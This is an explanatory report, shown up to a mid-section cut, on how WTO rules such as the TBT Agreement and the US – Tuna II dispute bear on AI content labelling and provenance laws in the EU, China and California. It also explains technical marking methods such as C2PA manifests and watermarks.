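# Trade law and conflicting national rules on AI labelling and provenance

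## World trade rules on labels, and how AI content is marked

AI labelling and provenance rules are laws that require companies, and sometimes users, to disclose that text, images, audio or video came from an AI system. The European Union has such rules in Article 50 of its AI Act, China in its Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content (the Labelling Measures), in force since September 2025, and California in its AI Transparency Act, operative since August 2026. Some provisions require a visible label, meaning a notice that people can see or hear, while others require a hidden mark that only software can read. Because the details differ, a company that offers one image generator in all three markets may have to mark the same picture in several ways.

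World trade law has dealt with differences of this kind before. Governments have long set their own rules on what must appear on a food package or a toy, and exporters have complained that these rules cost them money or shut them out of markets. The treaties that cover these complaints date from 1994, and their drafters had physical goods in mind.

### The WTO and its agreements

The World Trade Organization (WTO) opened in Geneva in 1995. Its more than 160 members use it to negotiate trade rules, monitor each other's compliance and settle disputes. Only members can bring a dispute, so a software company that objects to a foreign labelling law has to persuade its own government to bring one.

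Three WTO agreements matter for labels. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers trade in goods. Article I forbids members from favouring one foreign country's products over like products from another, and Article III forbids them from treating imports worse than like domestic goods. Article XX lists grounds, such as conservation, that can excuse a breach. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement) adds more detailed rules for product requirements and related testing. The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers services, and many of its duties bind a member only in sectors where it has made a commitment.

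The definitions in the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* leave out services. They take their vocabulary from a guide by two international standards organisations, ISO and IEC, which covers services as well as products and processes. A camera that writes provenance data into its photographs is plainly a product. A chatbot subscription looks more like a service, and lawyers have not settled whether a picture the chatbot delivers is a good or a service.

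### What the TBT Agreement requires

The agreement covers technical regulations, standards and conformity assessment. A technical regulation is a document that sets mandatory requirements for a product's characteristics or related production methods. It may deal exclusively with "packaging, marking or labelling requirements", so a rule that covers only labels can qualify. A standard can have the same content, but a recognised body approves it and compliance is voluntary. Conformity assessment is the testing, inspection or certification that shows whether a product meets a requirement. A laboratory test of whether a watermark survives compression would be an example.

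A measure's national name does not determine its category under the TBT Agreement. China calls GB 45438-2025, the technical companion to its Labelling Measures, a mandatory national standard. Because compliance is compulsory, it would be a technical regulation under the Agreement, if it concerns products at all.

Articles 2 and 3 of the agreement cover technical regulations, Article 4 and the Code of Good Practice in an annex cover standards, and Articles 5 to 9 cover conformity assessment. The later articles cover help for developing countries, a committee of all members, and disputes. Article 2 is the most important for labels.

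Article 2.1 forbids discrimination. A member must treat imported products no less favourably than like domestic products or like products from any other country.

Article 2.2 forbids unnecessary obstacles to trade. A technical regulation may restrict trade no more than is necessary to meet a legitimate objective, taking into account the harm that could follow if the objective were not met. The article lists national security, the protection of health and the prevention of deceptive practices among the legitimate objectives, but others can also qualify. A rule against passing off synthetic pictures as photographs would most obviously fall under the prevention of deceptive practices.

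Article 2.4 requires members to use relevant international standards that exist, or are about to be completed, as a basis for their technical regulations, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for the objective. Article 2.5 gives members an incentive to follow such standards. A regulation that does so and pursues one of the objectives named in Article 2.2 is presumed to create no unnecessary obstacle to trade, and a complainant has to rebut that presumption.

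Article 2.9 applies when a draft regulation may significantly affect trade and either departs from the relevant international standards or has none to follow. The government must then publish an early notice, notify other members through the WTO's Secretariat while it can still change the text, allow reasonable time for written comments, and take those comments into account. In urgent cases it may skip these steps and notify on adoption. The EU used this procedure to notify its draft AI Act in 2021, according to *Digital trade in the WTO TBT Committee* (Locks, 2023), a presentation by a lawyer at the Secretariat. Members can also complain about another member's measure in the TBT Committee by raising a "specific trade concern", which does not start a legal case.

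Some of the agreement's other provisions are less strict. Members should write regulations in terms of performance instead of design "wherever appropriate". A performance rule might require a hidden mark to survive ordinary compression, while a design rule would prescribe a particular data field. Members must also give "positive consideration" to accepting another member's different rule as equivalent, but they are not required to accept it.

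US states, including California, are not WTO members. Under Article 3, the United States must take "such reasonable measures as may be available" to make its states comply with Article 2. It must also notify their technical regulations, unless these are substantially the same as federal ones it has already notified. Article 3 makes members "fully responsible" for observance of Article 2, so a foreign government that objects to California's labels would take the matter to the US federal government.

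A formal dispute begins with consultations. If these fail, the complaining government can ask for a panel, usually of three people, which hears both sides and issues a report. Either party can in principle appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, but it has lacked the members to hear cases since December 2019. Once the WTO's members, sitting as the Dispute Settlement Body, adopt the reports, the loser gets a reasonable period to change its measure. The WTO cannot strike down a national law or award damages for past harm. If the loser does not comply, the WTO can authorise the winner to retaliate, typically by raising tariffs on the loser's goods up to a fixed annual sum.

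### The dolphin-safe tuna dispute

A dispute over a label on canned tuna, *US – Tuna II*, went through nearly all of these steps. In the Eastern Tropical Pacific, schools of tuna tend to swim beneath dolphins. Some fleets catch the tuna by chasing the dolphins and encircling them with a purse seine, a net that closes around the fish below. This is called setting on dolphins. Mexico's tuna fleet fishes almost exclusively in that part of the ocean and by this method.

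Many dolphins died each year as a result, and in 1999 an agreement to protect them came into force between countries including Mexico and the United States. It lets large vessels set on dolphins within mortality limits, and it treats tuna as dolphin-safe if no dolphin was killed or seriously injured in the catch. US law was stricter and barred sellers from calling tuna dolphin-safe if the fleet had caught it by setting on dolphins, even if the catch met the agreement's terms.

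The United States did not require the label, so Mexican tuna could enter the country without it, but American retailers and shoppers preferred cans that had it. The WTO Appellate Body's *United States* (2018), the last of its three reports on the case, repeats the finding that the label had "significant commercial value". Access to the label was therefore an advantage on the US market, and Mexico's main fishing method made its canners ineligible for it.

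Mexico requested consultations on 24 October 2008. It complained that tuna from most other countries could carry the label while Mexican tuna could not, according to the US Trade Representative's case page, *Measures Concerning the Importation, Marketing and Sale of Tuna and Tuna Products*. The case then went through three rounds, each about a different version of the US rule.

| Version of the US rule | Panel report | Appeal report | Final result under the TBT Agreement |
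|---|---|---|---|
| Original | September 2011 | May 2012 | Breach of the duty not to discriminate |
| As amended in 2013 | April 2015 | November 2015 | Still a breach |
| As amended in 2016 | October 2017 | December 2018 | No breach |

Mexico only partly won the first round. The Appellate Body found discrimination, but it overturned the panel's finding that the rule restricted trade more than necessary. It also held that the dolphin-safe definition in the 1999 agreement was not a relevant international standard, because that agreement was not open to every WTO member. On a preliminary point, it agreed with Mexico that the rule was a technical regulation. According to the WTO's official case summary, *US – Tuna II (Mexico)*, this was because the rule set the only legal terms for any statement about the dolphin safety of tuna products. A label can therefore fall under Article 2 even if no seller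 has to use it.

The two governments agreed that the United States would have thirteen months to comply. It published new documentation requirements on 9 July 2013, four days before the deadline. Mexico thought them inadequate, went back to the WTO and won again. In March 2016 Mexico asked for permission to impose $472.3 million a year in retaliation. Twelve days later the United States amended the rule again, adding more paperwork and a training course for ship captains.

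An arbitrator then worked out how much harm the 2013 version had done, while panels examined the 2016 version. On 22 May 2017 the WTO authorised Mexico to retaliate by up to $163.23 million a year. Five months later the panels found the 2016 version lawful. Mexico appealed but lost on 14 December 2018, and the WTO's members adopted the reports the following month. Mexico never used its authorisation, according to IR Global's *No Mexican Sanctions on U.S. Exports as WTO Ends Dolphin-Safe Tuna Case*.

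The authorised sum is less exact than it looks. *Mexico can retaliate to tune of $163 million in tuna dispute* (Raja, 2017) reports that the arbitrator estimated Mexico would have exported $185.88 million of canned tuna to the United States in 2014 without the label rule, then subtracted the $22.65 million it did export. That estimate came from an economic model, and the two sides disagreed about its central assumption. Mexico attributed the missing sales to the label rule, while the United States attributed them to weak demand for canned yellowfin. The arbitrator mostly accepted Mexico's account but doubted that every American retailer would stock the Mexican cans. Comparing prices for labelled and unlabelled tuna might have given a firmer answer, but the data did not exist.

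Through ten years of litigation, from 2008 to 2018, the United States kept the core of its rule, which denied the "dolphin-safe" label to tuna caught by setting nets on dolphins. It brought the rule into line with WTO law by changing the requirements for documents, training and checks.

### Labels, metadata, watermarks and fingerprints

Marks on digital content come off far more easily than the label on a can, often by accident, and how they come off depends on the marking method.

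Visible labels are the simplest kind, such as a caption, a logo over a picture, or a spoken announcement before a recording. People can read or hear them without special software. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) consider such marks useful for setting norms of disclosure among people who mean no harm, but weak against everyone else. Cropping a picture can remove its logo, and by October 2025 tools for removing the visible watermark of OpenAI's Sora 2 video generator had spread across the web. Labels are just as easy to forge. Anyone can paste an "AI-generated" badge onto a genuine photograph, which leaves viewers who trust the badge worse off than if they had seen no label.

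Provenance metadata is data attached to a file that records who or what made it and what happened to it afterwards. Photographers have used unsigned metadata for decades, and anybody with an editing program can rewrite it. C2PA, an industry coalition whose full name is the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, adds a digital signature, so that tampering shows. In version 2.2 of its specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the signed record goes by the name of manifest. (The word invites confusion, because California uses "manifest" for a visible label and "latent" for a hidden mark. China's terms are explicit and implicit.)

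A C2PA manifest has three parts. The assertions state which device or program made the file, when, with what edits, and whether AI was involved. Some of them contain hashes, short codes that software calculates from the file's bits and that change if the bits change. The claim is a data structure that lists the assertions. The claim signature is a digital signature on the claim, made with a private key, a secret number that only the signer holds. A camera or an image generator can create the manifest when it makes a picture and embed it in the picture file.

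Checking the result takes several steps:

1. The validator, a program or website, uses the public key in the signer's certificate to test the signature. If the claim has changed since signing, the test fails.
2. It checks the certificate: whether it comes from an authority on a list that C2PA maintains, and whether it was valid and unrevoked at the time of signing.
3. It recalculates the hashes from the file in front of it and compares them with those in the manifest.
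4. It shows the user who signed and what the assertions contain.

A pass proves less than many people assume. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critical study, reduces the specification's security claims to two: a validator can detect tampering with the credentials and changes to certain bits of the file. Even then, the hash used to detect changes to the file may skip an "exclusion range", where changes go unnoticed. A signature also cannot reveal an unrecorded edit or establish that the scene in a photograph was real, as *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out. The value of a pass depends on how far one trusts the signer. Cameras that work offline are a weak point because an owner may be able to tamper with them before they sign anything. C2PA responded with version 2.3, under which signing certificates reflect how secure the device or program is (C2PA, *Content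 Credentials*, 2026).

The bigger practical problem is that credentials are easily lost. Screenshots, re-encoding and most upload paths strip them, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). A person who saves a picture from one app and posts it in another can remove the manifest without knowing it was there, so the next viewer can infer very little from its absence. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that a missing manifest could be treated as suspicious only if all content, including genuine photographs, carried provenance data and platforms everywhere preserved it. That is far from the case today.

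Watermarks avoid part of this problem because they sit in the content itself. An encoder alters pixels or sound too slightly for people to notice, and a decoder later detects the pattern, which can survive a screenshot that destroys the metadata. However, a watermark often holds little more than an identification number that points to a fuller record elsewhere. Detecting a watermark is also less exact than checking a signature, since noise in the file can disturb it. Young and colleagues cite research in which attackers removed watermarks almost perfectly, with little effect on the quality of the picture or sound.

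Deciding who can read the mark is also difficult. If a developer publishes its decoder, attackers can test altered copies against it until one passes, but if the decoder stays private, a platform or regulator in another country cannot check the mark.

In fingerprinting, the developer of an image generator calculates a hash of each output and stores it in a database, leaving the file itself unchanged. Anyone with access can later hash a suspect picture and look for a match. An ordinary hash finds only exact copies, while a soft hash, which is calculated from a coarse version of the picture, tolerates small edits. Taking a screenshot cannot remove a fingerprint, but large edits prevent a match, and different pictures can produce the same soft hash. The method also works only as long as someone maintains the database and lets others search it. Young and colleagues consider fingerprinting a tool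 for manual forensic work and see no way for it to provide high-confidence public verification.

Microsoft's report has most confidence in combining a signed C2PA manifest with a watermark that leads back to a stored copy of the manifest if the original is missing. That preference is unsurprising, since Microsoft co-founded C2PA. But the report also expects sophisticated attackers, such as states, to defeat manifests, watermarks and fingerprints, and it warns of "reversal" attacks that make real content look synthetic. It identifies text as a hard case too. A C2PA manifest can be attached to a PDF or an Office document but not to a few copied sentences, and paraphrasing can erode a text watermark.

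### Four kinds of disclosure duty

Laws on AI transparency combine duties that work quite differently. Suppose a traveller opens a hotel chain's chat window, asks for a picture of a room with a sea view, and posts the picture on social media.

A duty to tell users that they are talking to a machine applies when the chat opens. It covers the conversation, and the hotel can meet it with one line on the screen. That notice does not accompany the picture.

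A picture can satisfy a duty to label AI content for people and fail a duty to mark it for machines, or the reverse. A labelling duty calls for a caption or logo that people see with the picture, perhaps on a site its publisher has never heard of. Governments can disagree about the label's wording, size, language and position. A marking duty involves metadata and watermarks, which viewers will not notice but a social media site's software might read. Here the disagreements are about formats, how much alteration a mark must survive, and who gets the decoder.

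The fourth duty, to disclose training data, requires the developer to publish information about the text and images its model learned from, usually for the benefit of copyright holders, researchers and regulators. It requires no change to the picture. The EU sets out the other three duties in Article 50 and this one separately.

The TBT definition of a technical regulation fits some of the four duties better than others. Labelling and marking come closest because they prescribe features of the content, much as the tuna rule governed words on a can. A notice in a chat window concerns how a company deals with its customers, so it looks more like a condition on a service. Training-data disclosure is harder to classify because it concerns how a developer made the model, and the definition covers production methods only if they relate to a product's characteristics.

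## What the EU, China and the United States require

The EU, China and California all want people to be able to tell when a picture came from an AI system, but they place the duties on different parties. The EU divides them between the company that makes the system and whoever publishes the result. China also requires social media platforms to check what their users upload. California started with the companies that make image, video and audio generators, and its duties for large platforms begin in January 2027.

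### The European Union

Article 50 of the AI Act distinguishes between providers and deployers, both of which the Act defines. A provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses such a system for anything other than personal, non-professional activity. A company that sells access to its image generator is a provider, and a hotel chain that makes advertisements with it is a deployer.

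Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act requires providers to design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious from the circumstances.

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. Their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as is technically feasible, taking into account cost, the type of content and the state of the art. Tools that only assist with standard editing, or that leave the user's material substantially unchanged, are exempt.

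Article 50(4) requires deployers to put visible labels on deep fakes, which the Act defines as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. Deployers must also label AI text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless the text has gone through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. If a deep fake is part of an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, deployers need only disclose that it exists, in a way that does not hamper enjoyment of the work.

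These duties also apply to companies outside the EU if people in the EU use their system's output, as *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) reports from the Commission's draft guidelines. Platforms that only host or transmit other people's content are generally not deployers, so Article 50 does not require them to inspect uploads. The EU's Digital Services Act puts separate duties on the largest platforms.

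The Act gives almost no technical detail, so companies turn to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which six independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 June. Signing is voluntary, and about 190 companies and other organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the Commission. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Signing is not conclusive proof of compliance, but it is the easier route. A company that does not sign must show that its own methods are good enough, and different national authorities will judge those methods case by case.

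For most pictures, audio and video, signatories must use two hidden marks: digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. The combination must survive compression, cropping, screenshots, and printing and rescanning. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and text shorter than 200 tokens (words or parts of words) needs no mark. Fingerprinting is optional. Providers may use a single technique if they can prove that it performs at least as well as the two marks combined. The Code names no metadata format, although IPTC (2026), which writes technical standards for the news industry, argues that only C2PA meets the criteria.

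Providers must also offer a free tool that detects their own marks. Those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for unusually heavy use, but not when the request comes from regulators, journalists, researchers or civil society groups. A watermark usually needs its own detector, so a viewer would have to try one company's tool after another. The Code therefore gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to connect their tools. They can adopt a common method for sending queries, put a public "signpost" in the content that points to the right detector, build a shared detector, or use a comparable solution.

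Under the Code, deployers should use a label whose main visual element is the capitalised acronym "AI", in English unless national language law rules that out. They may use the Commission's free icons, which meet this description, or design their own. Two of the three icons add the word "generated" or "modified", because people in user tests across several member states understood those versions better. A video needs the label at the start and, where possible, at intervals. A purely audio deep fake opens with a spoken notice or with a recognisable sound, if that sound is suitably explained to the public.

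Guidelines on the scope of Article 50 arrived late. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) is dated 20 July, less than two weeks before the duties began, and it postponed the guidelines' application until they were formally adopted in all languages. By 5 November, the web page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) listed them as adopted and offered 23 language versions. Much is still a matter of judgement. Garina expects disputes over where ordinary editing ends and a deep fake begins, and over what counts as an artistic work. She also notes that there is no common benchmark for testing the marks, so providers rely on their own tests for now.

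Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. A late amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave generators already on the market until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking duty in Article 50(2), as the law firm Lewis Silkin explains. That grace period, which did not cover newer generators or deployers, is now over. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to another law firm, Faegre Drinker.

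### China

China's rules took effect on 1 September 2025, eleven months before Article 50. The central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. GB 45438-2025, a mandatory national standard that took effect the same day, specifies the label measurements and data fields.

In China, the company that runs the generator has to add a visible label if its service is of a type listed in the country's 2022 rules on deep synthesis, the official term for techniques such as face-swapping and voice-cloning. The list covers services that could confuse or mislead the public, including simulated conversation, cloned voices and generated faces. Its last category is a broad one for services that generate or significantly alter content, and most generators of realistic pictures would fall under it. Unlike in the EU, the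 label has to be in place before anyone publishes the picture, and a file that a user downloads or exports must still contain it.

GB 45438-2025 specifies the form of the label. The text must combine "AI", or the Chinese term for artificial intelligence, with the Chinese word for "generated" (生成) or "synthesised" (合成). On a picture, the label must appear at an edge or corner, and the height of its characters must be at least 5% of the length of the picture's shortest side. A picture of 1,600 by 1,000 pixels needs characters at least 50 pixels high. A video must show the label for at least two seconds. Audio must carry either a spoken notice or a rhythm that spells "AI" in Morse code.

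The hidden mark goes into the file's metadata. The Labelling Measures require it to record that the content is synthetic, the service provider's name or code, and a reference number for the content. The standard arranges this information in a field called "AIGC", which has seven entries:

| Entry | What it records |
|---|---|
| Label | Whether the content is confirmed, possible or suspected AI output |
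| ContentProducer | Name or code of the company whose service made it |
| ProduceID | That company's reference number for the content |
| ReservedCode1 | Space for the producer's own integrity protection |
| ContentPropagator | Name or code of the platform that distributes it |
| PropagateID | That platform's reference number |
| ReservedCode2 | Space for the platform's own integrity protection |

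The reserved entries can hold a digital signature, but the standard does not require one. An unsigned AIGC field is as easy to forge as any other unsigned metadata. China encourages watermarks without requiring them.

Platforms then run a three-way test on what users post:

1. **Confirmed.** If the metadata contains a hidden mark, the platform adds a notice that the content is AI-generated.
2. **Possible.** If it finds no hidden mark but the user declares the content to be AI-generated, the notice tells viewers that it may be.
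3. **Suspected.** If it finds no hidden mark and the user has declared nothing, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI, the notice tells viewers that the content is suspected of being AI-generated.

In all three cases the platform also writes its own name or code and a reference number into the file's metadata. A picture that loses its metadata before it reaches the platform can drop from "confirmed" to "suspected", or pass without any notice. A genuine photograph can get the "suspected" notice if the platform's detection software misclassifies it.

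Users must also declare AI content when they post it and use the platform's labelling function. App stores must ask developers whether their apps offer generative AI and, if so, check their labelling materials. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or supply tools for doing so.

A user can ask the company behind a generator for a copy without the visible label. The company may provide one if its service agreement makes the user responsible for labelling, and it must then keep the relevant logs for at least six months. The Labelling Measures contain no exemption for art, satire or text that an editor has reviewed. They set no fines of their own and leave punishment to existing laws and regulations on online services.

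### California and the federal government

California's legislature passed SB 942, the California AI Transparency Act, in 2024 and has since amended it twice. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, delayed the act's start from January to 2 August 2026 and added requirements for platforms and cameras. The new date was meant to coincide with the EU's, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content*. The second amendment rewrote parts of the act eight weeks after it began to apply.

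When it took effect in August, the act applied to companies whose generators were publicly accessible in California and had more than a million monthly visitors or users. It covered images, video and audio but not text, as Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) sets out. Every output had to carry a hidden mark with a unique identifier for the content, the system's name and version, and the date. The 2024 text also required the provider's name. The mark had to be durable and consistent with widely accepted industry standards. Providers also had to give users the option of a visible label and offer the public a free detection tool. If a business that licensed the generator disabled the hidden mark, the provider had to revoke the licence within 96 hours of finding out.

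Governor Gavin Newsom signed the rewrite, SB 1000, on 30 September 2026, and it took effect immediately. It removes the million-user threshold, so the act now applies to anyone who produces a generator that is publicly accessible in California, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). It also narrows an exemption for media and entertainment products and changes the duties on detection, provenance data and licensees. Morgan Lewis reported that the bill, as it stood in August, replaced the detection tool with a "disclosure verification tool" under stricter privacy limits and deleted the visible-label option. That deletion would change little for people viewing pictures, because the 2024 act let users choose whether to add a visible label, and California has never required one on every AI picture.

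The remaining duties under *California Assembly Bill 853* start in stages. From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must detect provenance data that follows widely adopted specifications and let users see it, and they may not knowingly strip it. Sites that host AI generators may not knowingly offer ones that lack the hidden mark. Makers of cameras and other recording devices first produced for sale in California on or after 1 January 2028 must give users the option of a hidden mark in what they capture. In August 2026, the Assembly was considering a separate bill, AB 2713, to make provenance data survive downloads from platforms.

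Only the attorney general and other public lawyers can enforce the act. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A violation that continued for a year would cost about $1.8 million, far less than the EU's maximum fine.

The United States has no comparable federal law. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images, including AI-made ones, published without the subject's consent, but it doesn't require labels or marks. Other states have passed narrower rules. New York, for example, requires advertisers to disclose synthetic performers.

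President Donald Trump has tried to stop the states from setting their own AI rules. On 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones. The Commerce Department's list had to include laws that might violate the First Amendment by forcing AI companies to disclose information, and opponents of a labelling law could easily try to argue that it fits this description. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with burdensome laws. It directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state rules, and it called for draft legislation for Congress. The draft was to exempt state laws on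 child safety and a few other subjects, but not labelling.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Congress can override a state law by statute, courts can strike it down, and a federal agency can displace it if Congress has authorised the agency to do so. California's act took effect on schedule eight months after the order, and the state then widened it. The tone of the state's reply is clear from the title of Governor Newsom's press release on the AI bills he signed on 30 September, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). The law firm WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes those weeks as a sign of growing tension in American AI governance. For foreign companies, California's act remains the main source of US requirements on AI pictures.

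### South Korea and India

Other governments have also adopted labelling rules. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires companies to tell users in advance that a service uses generative AI and to label its output. The notice must be clearer for content that people could mistake for reality, while the rules for art are more flexible. Fines can reach 30 million won (roughly $20,000), but the government has promised not to impose them for at least the first year.

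India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026. Services that help users create realistic synthetic images, video or audio must label the output prominently and, where feasible, embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier. Large social media companies must ask users to declare synthetic content and use technical means to check the answers, much as in China. An earlier draft would have required the label to cover at least 10% of a picture's area, a size requirement quite unlike China's, but India dropped it from the final rules.

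### One picture in three markets

Suppose a hotel chain uses a US company's generator to make a picture of one of its real rooms with a sea view that the room does not have. The generator is open to the public in the EU, China and California, and the chain posts the picture on social media in all three places. The US company has signed the EU's Code.

In the EU, a hotel's picture of a room with an AI-generated view is probably a deep fake, because the room exists and a traveller would believe the view is real. A picture of an invented room in no particular hotel might not need a visible label in the EU. China and California would treat the two pictures alike.

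| | EU | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata in the file | Signed record that AI made the picture; names of the company and system are optional | AIGC field with status, provider's name or code, and content number; signature is optional | Provider, system and version, date and unique identifier, under the act as of August 2026 |
| Watermark in the picture | Compulsory for signatories of the Code | Optional | No set method, but the hidden mark must be durable |
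| Visible label on the picture | "AI" as the main element; the hotel is responsible | "AI" or its Chinese equivalent, plus 生成 or 合成, at least 5% of the shortest side; the generator adds it | None |
| Page around the picture | Nothing further if the picture has its label | Platform's notice: confirmed, possible or suspected | From January 2027, access to provenance data on large platforms |
| Means of checking | Free tool from the provider | Platform's own check | Free tool from the provider |

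A single file could probably meet all of these requirements. The generator would embed a watermark, draw a label such as "AI生成" in a corner, with the Latin letters large enough to dominate, and write China's AIGC field into the metadata. Finally, it would create and sign a C2PA manifest with the provider's name, the system and version, the date and an identifier. The order matters because adding the AIGC field after signing would make the hash check fail, and a validator would report that the file had been changed.

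The Chinese platform can cause this problem because it has to write its own name and reference number into the metadata after the upload, when the picture has already been signed. A traveller who saves the picture from that platform and opens it with a C2PA validator in Paris could then see a tampering warning, although everyone has obeyed the law. A platform that supports C2PA can avoid the warning by adding a new signed manifest that records its change and refers back to the original, but the Labelling Measures do not require this.

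The result also changes if the US company does not offer its generator to the public in mainland China. China's duties for generators then do not bind the company, and it has little reason to include an AIGC field. The hotel's Chinese office can still upload the picture, but a platform that looks only for that field will find nothing. If the office declares the picture to be AI-made, the platform tells viewers that it may be. If the office says nothing, the platform shows a "suspected" notice or none. The platform would present the picture's origin as uncertain even if the file's C2PA manifest records which system made it.

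The EU and California entries on hidden marks in the table look alike, partly by design. Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the California AI Transparency Act (CAITA), published a statement by the three experts who led the Code's work on marking in *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026). They wrote that the European marking and detection rules are "aligned with CAITA's provisions" and that the act had helped them negotiate the Code. In the University of Pisa's *EU AI Office Names Dino Pedreschi Vice-Chair of Working Group 1* (2026), Pedreschi, one of the three, also described the Code as an inspiration for legislation in California and said he was working with lawmakers there.

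All of these people have an interest in presenting the two texts as compatible. For pictures, though, a comparison mostly supports them, since both regimes require a durable hidden mark and a free way to check it. The statement covers only marking and detection. California has no equivalent of the European duty to label deep fakes visibly, and this act does not regulate AI text. The experts also wrote before SB 1000 changed California's rules, although Becker presented that bill as a step towards aligning them more closely with international standards.

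### Where the rules add up and where they clash

Most of the differences in the table only add work, and a company can comply with all the rules by doing that work. Two rules contradict each other only when obeying one means breaking the other. Even then, a company can often comply with both by serving different copies in different countries, so the hardest cases are those where a single copy has to satisfy two governments.

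China's requirement to include the provider's name or code in the metadata does not conflict with the Code. The Code tells signatories to keep privacy-sensitive and business-sensitive information out of the metadata, but it expressly encourages them to include the company's name. The Chinese content number could raise a privacy problem if it could be traced to an individual user. The Labelling Measures do not require that link, and a random number would avoid it.

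The regimes have similar rules on removing marks. China forbids malicious removal. Signatories of the Code must try to preserve metadata on material that users put into their systems, prohibit others from tampering with it, and refrain from selling tools that strip their marks. From 2027, California bars platforms from knowingly stripping provenance data. A hotel that replaces a Chinese label with the EU icon before publishing a picture in Europe removes the label, but hardly maliciously, since viewers can still learn that AI made the picture.

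Some rules allow a company to leave a label off but do not require it to. A Chinese user can request an unlabelled copy, and a Californian user could decline the visible label, but a deployer can still label the picture for the EU. China requires logs of unlabelled copies to be kept for six months. This could be hard to justify under European data protection law, which limits how long companies may keep personal data. A provider can avoid the problem by offering unlabelled copies only in China.

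The three regimes differ most on text, but their rules for it do not contradict each other. If a chatbot drafts a newspaper article and an editor reviews it, the EU requires no visible label as long as someone takes editorial responsibility. The chatbot's provider still has to watermark the text if it is long enough. California's act does not apply to the article. In China, the generator has to label text too, and anyone who posts the article on a platform has to declare that AI generated it. A publisher active in all three places can add the Chinese label for Chinese readers only, or for everyone.

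Artistic works come closest to a real conflict between the EU and Chinese rules. In the EU, a gallery that shows a video containing a deep fake can put the disclosure on the entrance ticket or in a leaflet. A signatory of the Code also commits to disclose in a way that does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work. China makes no such allowance, and its generators must put a conspicuous label on the opening frame or around the playback area. An artist might well feel that characters at 5% of the frame's shortest side spoil the picture. If the gallery has signed the Code and wants to show the same labelled copy in Shanghai and Berlin, it may be unable to comply with both the Code and the Chinese rules. The conflict is narrow, because Article 50 itself limits the disclosure required for artistic works but does not forbid a larger label. The artist can also ask the Chinese generator for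 an unlabelled copy to show in Berlin, with the notice on the ticket.

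## Whether AI output counts as a good or a service

A government challenging one of these rules at the WTO would first have to decide which agreement to invoke. If the hotel's picture is a good, the TBT Agreement applies, and the EU, China and the United States owe every other member its duties on discrimination, necessity, international standards and early notice. If the picture is a service, the GATS applies, and their duties depend largely on the commitments each made in 1994 or, for China, when it joined in 2001. The WTO agreements define neither "good" nor "service", and members have argued about how to classify downloads since 1998 without agreeing.

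### The test for a technical regulation

The Appellate Body developed the test in two disputes about ordinary goods. In *EC – Asbestos*, Canada, an asbestos exporter, challenged a 1996 French decree that banned asbestos and products containing it, with some exceptions. The panel considered the ban separately from its exceptions and concluded that the ban was not a technical regulation. The Appellate Body reversed that finding in 2001, treating the ban and the exceptions as an "integrated whole", according to the WTO's summary of the case.

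In *EC – Sardines*, Peru objected to a European regulation that allowed only one species, *Sardina pilchardus*, to be sold as "preserved sardines". Peru's canners used a different species, which they could still sell in Europe, but not under that name.

The WTO panel in *EU – Palm Oil (Malaysia)* (2024) restated the test that emerged from these cases. A document is a technical regulation if it meets three conditions:

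1. It applies to an identifiable product or group of products. It need not name them, since the regulated feature may be enough to identify them, as with anything that contains asbestos.
2. It lays down characteristics of the product, or related processes and production methods.
3. Compliance is mandatory.

Characteristics include any "objectively definable features, qualities, attributes, or other distinguishing mark" of a product. In the asbestos case, the Appellate Body added that they need not be physical properties such as size or hardness. It pointed out that the treaty's examples include marking and labelling requirements, so how a product is identified to buyers also counts. *Product Characteristics and PPMs* (International Economic Law and Policy Blog, 2013) reproduces an answer in which the EU cited this reading in a later dispute.

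### Camera, phone, download and cloud

California's duty on camera makers, which starts in 2028, easily meets the test. Cameras are identifiable products that pass through customs. The ability to embed a hidden mark is an objectively definable feature, and makers must build it in and switch it on by default, though users may turn it off.

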